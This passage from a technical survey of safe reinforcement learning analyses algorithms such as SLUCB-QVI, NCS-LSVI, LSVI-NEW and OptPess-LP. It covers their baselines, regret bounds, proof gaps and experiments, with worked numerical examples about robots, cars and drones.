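The bound uses the largest $\kappa$ over all states and steps. If the slack is 0.3 almost everywhere but 0.01 in one state, the factor with $H = 3$ rises from 21 to 601. The actual effect may be much smaller if the learner rarely reaches that state, because an earlier step in the proof sums the factors only over the states the learner visits.

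### Measuring the baseline one state at a time

A designer may know that $a_0(s)$ is safe without knowing its exact cost. For this case, Amani and colleagues use the same stopping test as Pacchiano and colleagues, so the learner first repeats $a_0(s)$ until it has a usable estimate of the slack. The number of plays this takes is between

$$\frac{16\log K}{(\tau-c_0)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{64\log K}{(\tau-c_0)^2}.$$

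For a run of 10,000 episodes, this is about 1,640 to 6,550 plays if the slack is 0.3 and at least 14,700 if it is 0.1. Each episode passes through step $h$ once, so it adds at most one play to the count for any state at that step. With a slack of 0.1, even a state in which every episode starts would therefore need more episodes than the run contains.

These figures assume cost noise of scale 1, which is large for costs between 0 and 1. With a known noise scale of 0.1, the learner would need a hundredth as many plays, or about 150 to 590 at a slack of 0.1.

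The larger problem, even with less noise, is that the count applies to each state and step separately. If a state comes up at a given step in one episode out of a hundred, the learner gets only about 100 plays there in 10,000 episodes. In a continuous state space, such as the positions and speeds of a car, the same state may never come up twice. The learner would then play the baseline everywhere and never finish measuring it. The error bars in this test are also valid only for one state and step at a time, each with a failure probability of up to $2/K$. With 100 states, three steps and 10,000 episodes, those probabilities could add up to 6%.

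The linear model suggests a way around this, because all the baseline costs at step $h$ depend on the same $d$ unknown parameters. Cost observations from one state's baseline therefore also help estimate another's. A learner could pool these observations and return to the baseline only where its cost is still too uncertain, much as S-COLTS does in bandits. The number of baseline plays would then depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. The 2021 paper doesn't analyse this, and it gives no regret bound for the version with separate counts.

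### Blended actions and lotteries

The argument for the bonus relies on blends of the baseline with better actions. To ensure that these blends exist, the paper assumes that in every state the set of available features is star-convex around the baseline's features.

Otherwise, the learner can get stuck on the baseline, as in this example with two actions, one state and one step per episode. The cost limit is 0.5. The baseline has features $(1,0)$, cost 0.2 and reward 0.3. The other action has features $(0,1)$, cost 0.4 and reward 0.9. Both are safe, but the learner knows only that the second action's cost lies between 0 and 1. Playing the baseline gives it no information about the second number in $\gamma$. Its data would look the same if the second action's cost were 0.8, so a learner that must stay safe can never try that action. It loses 0.6 in reward every episode, or 6,000 over 10,000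 episodes. If it could blend the actions, it could start with a 37.5% share of the second action, as in the earlier mixing example, and raise the share as it learned more.

Amani and colleagues illustrate the point with a similar pair of actions but a cost limit of 2. Costs in their model are at most 1, so every action meets that limit, and a learner that used this fact could try both actions immediately. A limit within the range of possible costs avoids this problem.

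Star-convexity is a demanding assumption in an MDP because an action's features also determine the probabilities of the next states. An action whose features are halfway between those of two others must lead to each next state with a probability halfway between theirs. That may be roughly true of a drug dose and the chance of a side effect, but it isn't true of a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Steering halfway between the two angles makes the car hit the obstacle, whereas an action with the halfway features would send it left half the time and right half the time.

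The paper's second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI (the R stands for "randomized"), chooses a probability distribution over actions in each state and requires only that the average cost stay within the limit. Any learner can randomize this way, so the algorithm doesn't need star-convexity. It uses the same bonus factor as SLUCB-QVI, and its regret bound has the same order.

As with OPLB, the drawback is that only the average cost is safe, and a single draw can exceed the limit. The guarantee is still stricter than a cumulative constraint, because a low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one later in the episode.

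### Two small experiments

Amani and colleagues first tested SLUCB-QVI on synthetic MDPs with five features, three steps per episode, a limit of 0.5 and noise of scale 0.01. They averaged the results over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each. In every state, the available features formed 100 line segments that started at the baseline, so the learner could find the best choice quickly, as with LC-LUCB. This search can be intractable on more general sets.

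The experiments compared SLUCB-QVI with two versions of LSVI-UCB. The first was given the true cost vector in advance and, as expected, obtained more reward than SLUCB-QVI. The second was not given the cost vector and maximised reward minus a penalty on cost, with penalty weights from 0.8 to 0.95. Higher weights led to fewer violations but also less reward. SLUCB-QVI had no violations.

The comparison with penalties is useful because a penalty is the obvious thing to try when no safe action is known. But the experiment doesn't test the algorithm exactly as the theorem states it, because the paper treats $\beta$ as a tuning parameter. The theoretical $\beta$ includes an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, $\beta$ would be about 61 in this experiment, and with a baseline cost of 0.2 the learner would multiply it by 21. Scores are capped at $H = 3$, so an action would stay at the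 cap until the learner had tried its direction about 180,000 times, and all promising actions would be tied for the entire run.

The second experiment used Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid, here with 100 squares, to reach a goal while avoiding dangerous squares. With probability 0.9 the agent moved in the direction it chose, and it slipped to each side with probability 0.05. The cost of a move was the probability of landing on a dangerous square, with a limit of 0.1. The agent was told a safe move for every square. RSLUCB-QVI ran for 10 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over 20 agents.

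SLUCB-QVI's success rate and return were similar to those of CISR, a method in which a teacher steps in to keep the agent away from danger. However, CISR had 10,000 steps per episode, ten times as many as SLUCB-QVI. The methods also received different kinds of help, with SLUCB-QVI given a list of safe moves and CISR given a teacher with an optimised strategy for stepping in.

Frozen Lake also shows that a per-step limit can allow a high risk over a whole episode. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 18 moves would stay within the limit every time but have an 85% chance of ending up on a dangerous square. Keeping the total risk over 18 moves below 10% would require a limit of about 0.006 per move. The baseline's slack could then be at most 0.006, and with 1,000 steps per episode the theoretical bonus factor would exceed 300,000.

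### The gap in the regret proof

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out an error in the proof of SLUCB-QVI's regret bound. The error concerns the learner's estimates of future reward.

To fit $w_h$, the learner averages the estimated values of the next states it has seen. It computed those values from the same data, so the chance events that made a state come up unusually often may also have made its estimated value too high. The usual error bars assume that the values were fixed before the data arrived, which isn't true here.

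Jin and colleagues solve this problem for LSVI-UCB with a finite list of value functions, chosen so that every function the algorithm could produce is close to one on the list. The error bars then only have to hold for every function on the list at once. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number, and the error bars widen with the square root of its logarithm.

Without constraints, the list is easy to make. A state's value is the highest $Q$ among a fixed set of actions, so if two $Q$ functions never differ by more than 0.01, neither do the resulting values. The 2021 proof uses this argument for SLUCB-QVI, but SLUCB-QVI takes the highest $Q$ within an *estimated* safe set, which also depends on the data. The same $Q$ function can therefore give very different values if the estimated safe sets differ.

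An example from the 2025 paper shows how large the difference can be. The action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1/3 or between 2/3 and 1, and its value is $a$. In state $s$, an action is safe if $\gamma s a \le \tau$. If $\tau = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, the action 2/3 is just safe in state 1, and the state's value is 2/3. If the estimate of $\gamma$ rises to 0.76, that action no longer counts as safe, the best remaining one is 1/3, and the state's value halves.

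The same jump happens at $\gamma = 0.375$ in state 2, at 0.25 in state 3, and so on. The pattern of values changes at each of these points, and each pattern needs its own entry on the list, so the covering number is at least the number of states. A million states would be tolerable, because only the logarithm of the covering number matters. But linear MDPs allow infinitely many states, and then no finite list is long enough.

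The error doesn't affect the safety guarantee, because the safety test uses only the confidence set for $\gamma_h$, which the learner builds from cost readings without estimates of future reward. The regret bounds for safe bandits aren't affected either, because a bandit has no future states to value.

### The repair

When the set of features is star-convex, Roknilamouki and colleagues can fix the proof by comparing two value functions through a third, which combines the scores of the first with the safe set of the second. The old argument applies to the second and third functions because they share a safe set. The first and third differ only in their safe sets.

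Star-convexity keeps this last difference small. Suppose the parameters of the two safety tests differ by $\Delta$. If an action passes the first test, a blend of it with the baseline passes the second, with a share of at least

$$\frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+\Delta}.$$

For $\Delta = 0.01$, this is 97% when the slack is 0.3 and 75% when it is 0.03. A small change in the test therefore changes the value only slightly, so the value no longer jumps. With less slack, the list has to be finer and therefore longer.

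The longer list adds only a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(1/(\tau-c_0))}$ to the regret bound. With five features, 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.01$, it widens the error bars on future reward by about 4% when the slack is 0.3 and 14% when the slack is 0.01, if the constant in front stays the same.

The corrected theorem applies to a modified version of SLUCB-QVI. The original uses a single $\beta$ for both future reward and cost, although cost is much easier to estimate. The new version has a separate error bar for each and multiplies only the cost error bar by $2H/(\tau-c_0)$. In the setting of the synthetic experiment, the multiplier for the cost error bar is about 2.3, compared with 61 for the shared $\beta$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the part of the regret bound that grows as the slack shrinks is $H\sqrt{d}$ times smaller than in the 2021 paper. For large problems, this gain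 outweighs the extra logarithm.

### Disconnected actions: NCS-LSVI

The repaired proof still needs blends of actions, which real constraints often rule out. Roknilamouki and colleagues give the example of a car that wants to join a main road as another car approaches. It can wait, or it can accelerate and merge first, but at a speed in between it would hit the other car. The available actions therefore form two separate groups.

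Their algorithm for such cases, NCS-LSVI (Non-Convex Safe Least Squares Value Iteration), replaces star-convexity with two local conditions. First, within the flat surface that contains every feature vector of a linear MDP, all points within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the baseline's feature vector must be available. Second, if an action's cost is within $\iota$ of the limit $\tau$, the learner must be able to blend the action with the baseline at least until the cost has fallen to $\tau - \iota$. Any feature vectors between these two regions can be missing.

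In the first phase, which lasts $K'$ episodes, the learner plays random actions at distance $\epsilon$ from the baseline. These actions are all safe because the cost vector has length at most $\sqrt d$ and the algorithm requires $\epsilon < (\tau-c_0)/\sqrt d$. As in Safe-LUCB, random exploration narrows the error bars in every direction, but here its purpose is to stabilize the estimated safe set. With high probability, the set at the end of the phase includes every action with a cost below $\tau - \iota$, and small changes in the estimate don't remove any of them. Only actions close to the limit can drop out, and the second condition guarantees each of them a substitute with a slightly lower cost. The jump from 2/3 to 1/3 can't occur, because it requires a gap in the actions just below the limit.

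The learner then continues with the modified version of SLUCB-QVI. Its regret has the same order as in the star-convex case, plus the regret from the first phase, which is proportional to $1/(\epsilon^2\iota^2)$. This extra term grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, but it can be very large. With the settings of the synthetic experiment and $\epsilon = \iota = 0.1$, the formula requires almost nine million episodes of random exploration. The designer also has to know $\epsilon$ and $\iota$ to set the length of the first phase. Roknilamouki and colleagues say it is still open whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on $1/(\epsilon^2\iota^2)$.

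NCS-LSVI was tested on a simulation of the merging problem with three steps per episode. The car had to travel as far as possible without leaving its lane, and the exact effect of its controls on its speed was unknown. The baseline was to move forward at almost zero speed. A separate module, trained beforehand, blocked any action that could cause a collision. The algorithm therefore had to learn only how to keep the car in its lane, and the experiment didn't test whether it could learn to avoid collisions.

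The car never left its lane in any of the tests. With 2,000 episodes of random exploration, the learner's regret levelled off as the car learned to accelerate and merge first. (The paper gives the total length of the run as 1,000 episodes, which can't be right for this test.) With the simulation's six features, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem requires at least 36,000 episodes of exploration, whatever the value of $\iota$. The algorithm may therefore work well with far less exploration than its guarantee requires, although one simulated junction is weak evidence for that. In a second test without the other car, the actions were star-convex, and the learner did well with no exploration phase, as the corrected theorem predicts.

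Creeping forward is a safe baseline at this junction because the car starts where it can wait. Like SLUCB-QVI, NCS-LSVI requires a safe action in every state, but a car going too fast to stop may not have one.

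## A safe route when some states are unsafe: LSVI-NEW

Accelerating toward an icy bend can look harmless, but a few seconds later the car may be going too fast for braking or steering to keep it on the road. To stay safe in such an environment, a learner needs a whole route that it can follow safely to the end of the episode.

### How a low-cost move can lead to a dead end

Suppose a robot has to cross a hillside, and every move must cost at most $\tau = 0.5$. After three moves, it reaches the goal, a safe state, and the episode ends at step 4.

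| Step | State | Action | Possible next states | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Take the path | Terrace | 0.2 |
| 1 | Start | Enter the gully | Gully floor | 0.1 |
| 2 | Terrace | Walk | Meadow | 0.2 |
| 2 | Terrace | Scramble | Meadow or scree | 0.3 |
| 2 | Gully floor | Continue | Scree | 0.1 |
| 3 | Meadow | Walk | Goal | 0.2 |
| 3 | Scree | Go left | Goal | 0.8 |
| 3 | Scree | Go right | Goal | 0.7 |

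A robot that checks only the cost of its next move may enter the gully, because the first two moves there cost 0.1 each. It then reaches the scree, where even the cheaper move exceeds the limit by 0.2.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) calls a state unsafe if every action there could exceed the limit. The scree is unsafe in this sense. The gully floor isn't, but the robot must avoid it too, because the only way out leads to the scree. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) calls states like the gully floor "potentially unsafe".

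### The seed and the possible next states

Shi and colleagues' algorithm is LSVI-NEW (Least-Square Value Iteration by lookiNg ahEad and peeking backWard). Its baseline is a seed safe subgraph, a set of states and actions that the learner can follow from the first step to the last without a violation. In the example, the seed could be the path, the terrace and the meadow. The learner also knows the cost $c_0$ of one seed transition at each step, which is 0.2 in the example.

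The seed must include a safe action for every state its own actions can lead to. If walking from the terrace could also take the robot to a ledge, the seed would need a safe action for the ledge. It doesn't need one for the scree, because its actions never lead there.

The cost of a move can depend on where the robot ends up, and the limit applies to every possible outcome. If scrambling cost 0.3 when it went well and 0.6 when the robot slipped, it would be unsafe even if slips were very rare. The learner knows the rewards, but it has to learn the costs and the transition probabilities, which are both linear in known features of the whole transition:

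$$\mathbb{P}_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a,s'), \mu_h\rangle, \qquad c_h(s,a,s') = \langle \phi(s,a,s'), \gamma_h\rangle.$$

This is a linear mixture MDP. Shi and colleagues use it instead of a linear MDP because, they argue, every state of a linear MDP can eventually be reached from every other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. Their claim about linear MDPs isn't true in general, since any MDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear MDP, including the one above.

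The learner must also know in advance which next states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues argue that any safe algorithm needs this knowledge to keep regret from growing in proportion to the length of the run. A learner that wrongly believes scrambling can lead to the scree will never scramble, even if that is the best choice, and one that wrongly rules out the scree may end up on it.

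Experience is a poor substitute for this knowledge. If each scramble had a 1% chance of reaching the scree, 300 in a row would still all end in the meadow about 5% of the time. The requirement is also hard to state for a real robot, whose motors and sensors have small random errors. If the designer counts every conceivable error, almost any state may be a possible next state, and no action is safe. If the designer ignores the rarest errors, the safety guarantee doesn't cover them.

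### Working backwards from the last step

LSVI-NEW runs its first $K'$ episodes inside the seed to collect cost measurements. The proof relies on these measurements to narrow the error bars in every direction that the known costs don't determine. This works only if the seed contains enough variety. In the hillside example, the seed always produces the same three transitions, so repeating it would give no information about the cost of the others.

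The theorem also requires this phase to be long. With five features, three steps, 10,000 episodes and a failure probability of 1%, the formula for $K'$ gives about 4,300 episodes even if the error-bar multiplier $\beta$ and the bound on the features are both 1. If $\beta$ is instead 61, as calculated earlier for SLUCB-QVI in a setting of this size, the formula gives more than 260,000 episodes.

After this phase, the learner computes its safe sets before every episode, from the last step back to the first. It estimates the cost of each transition as SLUCB-QVI does, starting from the known cost $c_0$. Let $N_h(s,a)$ be the set of possible next states and $\tilde c_h$ the pessimistic cost. An action passes if

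$$\max_{s' \in N_h(s,a)} \tilde c_h(s,a,s') \le \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_h(s,a) \subseteq \text{estimated safe states at step } h+1.$$

The first condition covers the move, and the second covers everything after it. A state counts as safe if at least one of its actions meets both conditions.

In the example, the meadow passes at step 3 and the scree fails. At step 2, walking from the terrace passes, but scrambling fails because it might lead to the scree. The gully floor has no action that passes, so at step 1 the learner rules out the gully. The safety proof also works backward through the steps, showing that if every state in the set for step $h+1$ is safe, then every state in the set for step $h$ is safe too. With high probability, the learner therefore never violates the limit.

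New data about a late step can change what the learner may do at the first step. Suppose that going right on the scree has a true cost of 0.4, and the learner's estimate is 0.4 ± 0.15. The pessimistic cost is 0.55, so the gully is unavailable. Once cost readings from related transitions narrow the error bar to 0.10, the scree, the gully floor and the gully all become available at once.

### Three extra bonuses

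Within these sets, LSVI-NEW picks the action with the highest optimistic score. As in earlier algorithms, the score includes a bonus for uncertainty about future reward. LSVI-NEW adds three more because uncertainty about cost can keep the learner off the best route in several ways:

- **The move itself.** The best action may not have passed the cost test yet. The first bonus is proportional to the largest cost error bar among the action's possible next states.
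- **Later moves.** The learner may know the exact cost of entering the gully and still be unable to enter, because it is unsure about the scree. The second bonus is proportional to the largest error bar on any route that starts from the current state.
- **Earlier moves.** A learner that can't yet enter the gully never reaches the states beyond it. The third bonus, based on the error bar at step 1, raises the scores of the states it does reach, so that they are at least as high as the value of the states it is missing.

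The learner and the best policy may pass through entirely different states, so the usual proof of optimism, which shows that the learner never underestimates the value of any state, doesn't work here. With the three bonuses, Shi and colleagues can compare the value of a state on the best route with the learner's score for a different state at the same step.

### Regret and its conditions

Up to logarithms, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

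$$\frac{d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt{K}}{\tau - c_0 - \xi},$$

where $c_0$ is the highest of the known seed costs. Apart from the new term $\xi$, this is the same order as the bound for SLUCB-QVI. The gap in SLUCB-QVI's original proof doesn't carry over, because LSVI-NEW pairs the outcomes of each past episode with the value estimates it had before that episode began.

The term $\xi$ accounts for the effect of chance on cost. It equals the assumed bound on the length of the parameter vectors times the largest distance between the features of two next states that the same action can lead to. If $\tau = 0.5$, $c_0 = 0.2$ and $\xi = 0.1$, then $\xi$ reduces the usable slack from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises the regret bound by half.

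In a tabular problem, $\xi$ can use up all the slack. If every transition has its own feature, the features of two next states are $\sqrt2$ apart. For an action with two possible next states, the vector $\mu_h$ must contain both probabilities, so its length is at least $1/\sqrt2$. This makes $\xi$ at least 1, which is more than the entire limit in the example. The safety guarantee still holds, but the regret bound is informative only when the possible outcomes of each action have similar features.

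The bound also requires star-convexity, so that the learner can blend an uncertain action with the seed. Shi and colleagues justify this with the earlier example of a learner that has two separate actions and can never test the second. They state the condition for every state, but it can't fully hold in an unsafe one, so it makes sense only for states that the learner could safely use. If the robot on the scree could blend "go right" (cost 0.7) equally with the seed's step-3 move (cost 0.2), the blend would cost 0.45 and the scree would not be unsafe.

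The last assumption is that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, which means that actions with similar features have similar rewards and lead to similar situations later. Without the condition on rewards, the learner could find a safe action very close to the best one and still earn much less. The condition on transitions means that a slight difference early in the episode can't take the learner somewhere quite different. It fails, for example, when a robot can pass a boulder on either side and each side leads to a different valley.

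Shi and colleagues tested LSVI-NEW in two simulated environments. The first was synthetic, with three steps per episode. In the second, a robot crossed a 10 × 10 map with rocks and cliffs, and could move in a different direction from the one it chose. They compared LSVI-NEW with algorithms including UCRL, which ignores the limit, and sMDP, which was designed for deterministic transitions.

| Algorithm | Reward, synthetic | Episodes with a violation | Reward, robot | Episodes with a violation |
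|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-NEW | 1.53 | 0% | 53.6 | 0% |
| SLUCB-QVI | 1.59 | 83% | 54.9 | 71% |
| UCRL | 1.78 | 91% | 59.6 | 81% |
| sMDP | 0.85 | 0% | 33.1 | 0% |

LSVI-NEW earned 2% to 4% less than SLUCB-QVI and had no violations. SLUCB-QVI's guarantee assumes that every state has a safe action, which isn't true in these environments, so its violations don't contradict the guarantee. They show how often a learner can violate the safety constraint if it checks each step separately.

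### What Theorem 3 proves

Shi and colleagues' Theorem 3 is a lower bound. In long enough runs, every safe algorithm has on some problem a regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{dH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\; \frac{H}{24\,(\tau-c_0-\xi)^2}\right\}.$$

For $H = 3$, the second term is 12.5 if the usable slack is 0.1, and 1,250 if it is 0.01.

Like the proof of Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound for bandits, Shi and colleagues' proof compares two problems. Action 4 is slightly above the limit in one and slightly below it in the other. With noise of scale 1 and a usable slack of 0.01, telling the problems apart takes at least 2,500 trials of action 4.

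But a learner that must respect the limit at every step can't try action 4, and it can't tell from the other actions which problem it is in. As in the earlier two-action example, it therefore keeps missing the best choice when action 4 is safe, and its regret grows in proportion to $K$ regardless of the slack. The lower bound is still correct, but this pair of problems doesn't show how regret depends on slack when the learner can use blends.

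Theorem 3 doesn't show that a safe algorithm with slowly growing regret needs a known safe action in every state, though Roknilamouki and colleagues cite it as proof of this. Both problems in the proof contain two other actions that are safe, and the proof doesn't cover a learner that lacks a known safe action.

Shi and colleagues argue for a seed separately, when they introduce the assumption. They say that without a seed, the learner can't avoid unsafe states and actions in the first episode. This is the first-round argument applied to a whole episode. It supports the need for some safe way through the first episode, but not for a safe action in every state, which LSVI-NEW doesn't require.

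### How hard is it to find a safe route?

Shi and colleagues suggest taking the seed from an existing strategy or from trials, even if its reward is low. For a bandit, this means checking one action, but in reinforcement learning the seed needs a safe action for every situation that chance could produce during an episode. If each action has three possible outcomes that never overlap, an episode with ten moves has $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, possible endings.

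Records of past runs provide only statistical evidence. If a company has used a strategy 1,000 times without a violation, the chance of a violation per run could still be about 0.3%. Over 10,000 episodes, that would mean about 30 violations, whereas LSVI-NEW assumes that the seed has none. Trials also need to be safe themselves or take place somewhere a violation does no harm.

In some environments, a seed is easy to find. If a robot can stay at its charging station for the whole episode, waiting there is a safe route with only one state. Assuming that one such route is known is much weaker than assuming that a safe action is known in every state.

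### Recent work that asks for less

Several papers from 2026 relax the requirement to know the possible next states. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) lets the learner start with a set of next states that is too large, as long as it contains the true one. The learner explores where every state in these sets is safe, and uses the data to shrink the sets elsewhere. Smaller sets make more actions available, which provide more data. The method had no violations in standard control tasks.

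Data from nearby actions can rule out a next state for an action the learner hasn't tried. This partly answers Shi and colleagues' argument that a learner with too large a set of possible next states will never try the best action. It works only if similar actions have similar effects, and the method also assumes that each action has just one true outcome.

When outcomes are random, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the set of next states from samples. The method requires a known minimum probability for every transition that can occur. If this minimum is 5%, for example, 90 tries of an action are enough to reduce the chance of missing a particular next state to 1%. But if the action might be unsafe, a learner with a strict limit can't try it that many times. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes,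 like LSVI-NEW, that the possible next states are known but their probabilities are not. Its method blocks risky actions and becomes less restrictive as the probability estimates improve.

Other methods start from a small safe region instead of a complete route. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026), a rover is given a few safe starting locations and the effect of every move, but not the danger of the rest of the terrain. The method assumes that danger, measured as a cost, changes gradually with distance. If a location has a pessimistic cost estimate of 0.3, the limit is 0.5 and cost can rise by at most 0.1 per metre, everything within two metres is safe. The rover enters a new location only if it can get there and back through safe ones. On real Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe locations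 as an earlier one, without violating the safety limit.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to random movements, such as skidding on sand. The robot must start in a region where it always has a safe action, and it must know the probabilities of its random movements, whereas LSVI-NEW learns them. Both methods require a safe starting place instead of a full route, but they also require more knowledge of how the robot moves.

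Xiong and colleagues assume neither a seed nor known next states, but they allow some violations. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, treats every action as safe until it has evidence otherwise. It records each next state it observes and works backwards to find potentially unsafe states. Its total violation grows like the square root of the product of the number of states and the number of steps, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, the total stays bounded apart from logarithmic factors. Zuo and colleagues likewise assume only that a safe policy exists from the starting state, and they limit the total violation instead of ruling it out.

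A human expert can also replace the seed. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states, so it doesn't have to try dangerous actions itself. Both its regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, even if some mistakes are permanent. However, the regret bound grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for states described by $n$ numbers. With $n = 5$ and a million steps, that is about 316,000, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is weak for problems with many features.

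## A safe policy under a limit on total cost: OptPess-LP and its successors

A drone can draw a lot of power for a few seconds while it climbs, as long as its battery lasts for the whole flight. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, use a similar example to argue that a limit on every step can be needlessly strict. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the limit usually applies to an episode's expected total cost instead. If each step costs between 0 and 1, an episode of $H$ steps costs between 0 and $H$, and a policy $\pi$ is safe if

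$$V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \tau.$$

The baseline is now a whole policy $\pi_0$ with expected total cost $c_0$, and the slack is still $\tau - c_0$. Suppose a drone's flight has three legs and a total cost limit of $\tau = 1.5$. Its usual route costs 0.8 for the climb and 0.1 for each of the other two legs, so $c_0 = 1.0$ and the slack is 0.5. A limit of 0.5 on each leg, which also adds up to 1.5, would rule out the climb.

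This kind of baseline is easier to find than a safe action for every state or a route that is always safe. A state where every action has a high cost is acceptable as long as $\pi_0$ rarely reaches it. The learner can also mix any two policies by choosing one at random before the episode, because the expected total cost is then a weighted average of theirs. The learner therefore doesn't need a star-convex set of actions.

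However, the limit covers only the average cost. If the usual route cost 0.8 on nine flights out of ten and 2.8 on the tenth, $c_0$ would still be 1.0. If the battery held 1.5, the drone would run out of power on one flight in ten and still meet the constraint.

Planning is also harder than under a per-step limit. Whether the policy can take a high-cost action in one state depends on what it does in the others, so the learner can't just work backwards and pick the best action in each state. The best safe policy may also have to randomize. A linear program can find it. The program's variables are the probabilities, at each step, of being in a given state and taking a given action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities.

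### OptPess-LP

Liu and colleagues developed two algorithms for CMDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions. OptPess-LP is for a learner that knows a strictly safe policy $\pi_0$ and its cost $c_0$. In each of $K$ episodes, it takes these steps:

1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past visits. An action that it has tried $N$ times in a given state and step has an error bar of $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$, where $Z = \log(16S^2AHK/\delta)$.
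2. It adds $(1+HS)\beta$ to each cost estimate. The part $HS\beta$ covers errors in the transition probabilities, which could lead to higher costs later in the episode.
3. It computes the total cost of $\pi_0$ with these pessimistic costs. If the result is at least $(\tau+c_0)/2$, it plays $\pi_0$.
4. Otherwise, it solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all policies whose pessimistic total cost is at most $\tau$.

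The third step is needed because the linear program uses only the pessimistic costs. Early on, even $\pi_0$ can exceed the limit under those costs, although the learner already knows it is safe. OPLB avoids this problem in bandits by treating the baseline's share of each action's cost as known. Kitamura and colleagues explain that this is hard to copy here because the limit applies to policies, which may not correspond to a single vector.

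Stopping at the halfway point leaves at least half of the slack for something better than the baseline. As in the bandit proofs, the learner could mix the best safe policy with $\pi_0$, and an enlarged reward bonus makes up for the reward the mixture gives up. The bonus is $(1+HS)\beta$ multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{4H}{\tau-c_0},$$

which is 25 in the drone example. SLUCB-QVI has a 2 in place of the 4. The difference arises because OptPess-LP can count on only half of the slack.

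With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected total cost stays within the limit in every episode. Up to logarithms, regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK} \;+\; \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{\tau-c_0,\,(\tau-c_0)^2\}}.$$

The second term includes the reward lost while the learner plays the baseline.

### How long the learner plays the baseline

The drone example shows how large that loss can be. Suppose the drone has three states and two actions, its moves are perfectly predictable, and the run has a million flights with $\delta = 0.01$. The baseline then takes the same three actions on every flight, and after $n$ flights each has an error bar of $\sqrt{25.2/n}$.

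The pessimistic cost of one leg can exceed its true cost by up to $(2+HS)\beta = 11\beta$, or $33\beta$ over three legs. The learner can leave the baseline once this excess is below half of the slack, which happens after at most

$$n \approx \frac{4 \times 33^2 \times 25.2}{(\tau-c_0)^2} \approx \frac{110{,}000}{(\tau-c_0)^2}$$

flights. That is about 110,000 flights if the slack is 1 and 440,000 if it is 0.5. With a slack of 0.25, even the most favourable cost readings would require almost 1.2 million flights, so the learner would play the baseline for the whole run.

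Almost all of this wait comes from uncertainty about where the drone will go next, rather than about cost. Without the term $HS$, the learner would need about one-thirtieth as many flights.

If the learner doesn't know $c_0$, it can estimate $c_0$ by repeating $\pi_0$, with the same kind of stopping test as in the bandit case. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues then run OptPess-LP with an upper estimate of $c_0$. This estimate is at most halfway between $c_0$ and $\tau$, so the learner can still use at least half of the true slack.

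According to the appendix, the measurement takes at most

$$1 + \frac{16\log(2K/\delta)}{H(\tau-c_0)^2}$$

episodes. The $H$ in the denominator can't be right in general, because it would mean that the total cost of a longer episode is easier to measure. The error bar in the appendix fits the average cost per step, whereas the limit applies to the total, whose error is $H$ times as large. A wider error bar fixes this, and even then the measurement is short compared with the wait for OptPess-LP.

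### When the learner knows only that a safe policy exists

Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for cases where some policy is known to have an expected total cost of $c_0 < \tau$, but which policy is unknown. The algorithm can't rule out a violation in the first episode, so it limits the violation over the whole run.

The algorithm puts a price on cost. In episode $k$, it takes these steps:

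1. It estimates both reward and cost optimistically, adding $(1+HS)\beta$ to each reward and subtracting the same amount from each cost.
2. It chooses the policy with the highest value of reward minus $\lambda_k/\eta_k$ times cost, where $\lambda_k$ sets the price and $\eta_k = (\tau-c_0)H\sqrt{k}$.
3. It updates $\lambda_k$ using the chosen policy's estimated total cost:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \text{estimated cost} + \epsilon_k - \tau\}.$$

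Because cost now counts as negative reward, the learner can find the policy by working backwards through the episode, which takes much less computation than solving a linear program.

The term $\epsilon_k$ is a safety margin that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. It makes the Lagrange multiplier increase even when the estimated cost is exactly at the limit. Over the whole run, the sum of these margins exceeds the total error in the cost estimates, so the violation bound doesn't grow with $K$. The regret bound has the same leading term as that of OptPess-LP.

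The constant in the violation bound can be very large. Its main part is of order $C(H-\tau)$, where $C$ is the episode from which the margin $\epsilon_k$ stays below half of the slack. In the drone example with a slack of 0.5, $C$ is about 55 million flights, which makes the bound about 80 million. A run of a million flights can't exceed the limit by more than 1.5 million in total, however badly the drone behaves, so the bound is informative only for much longer runs.

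Liu and colleagues also measure violation in a way that gives credit for caution:

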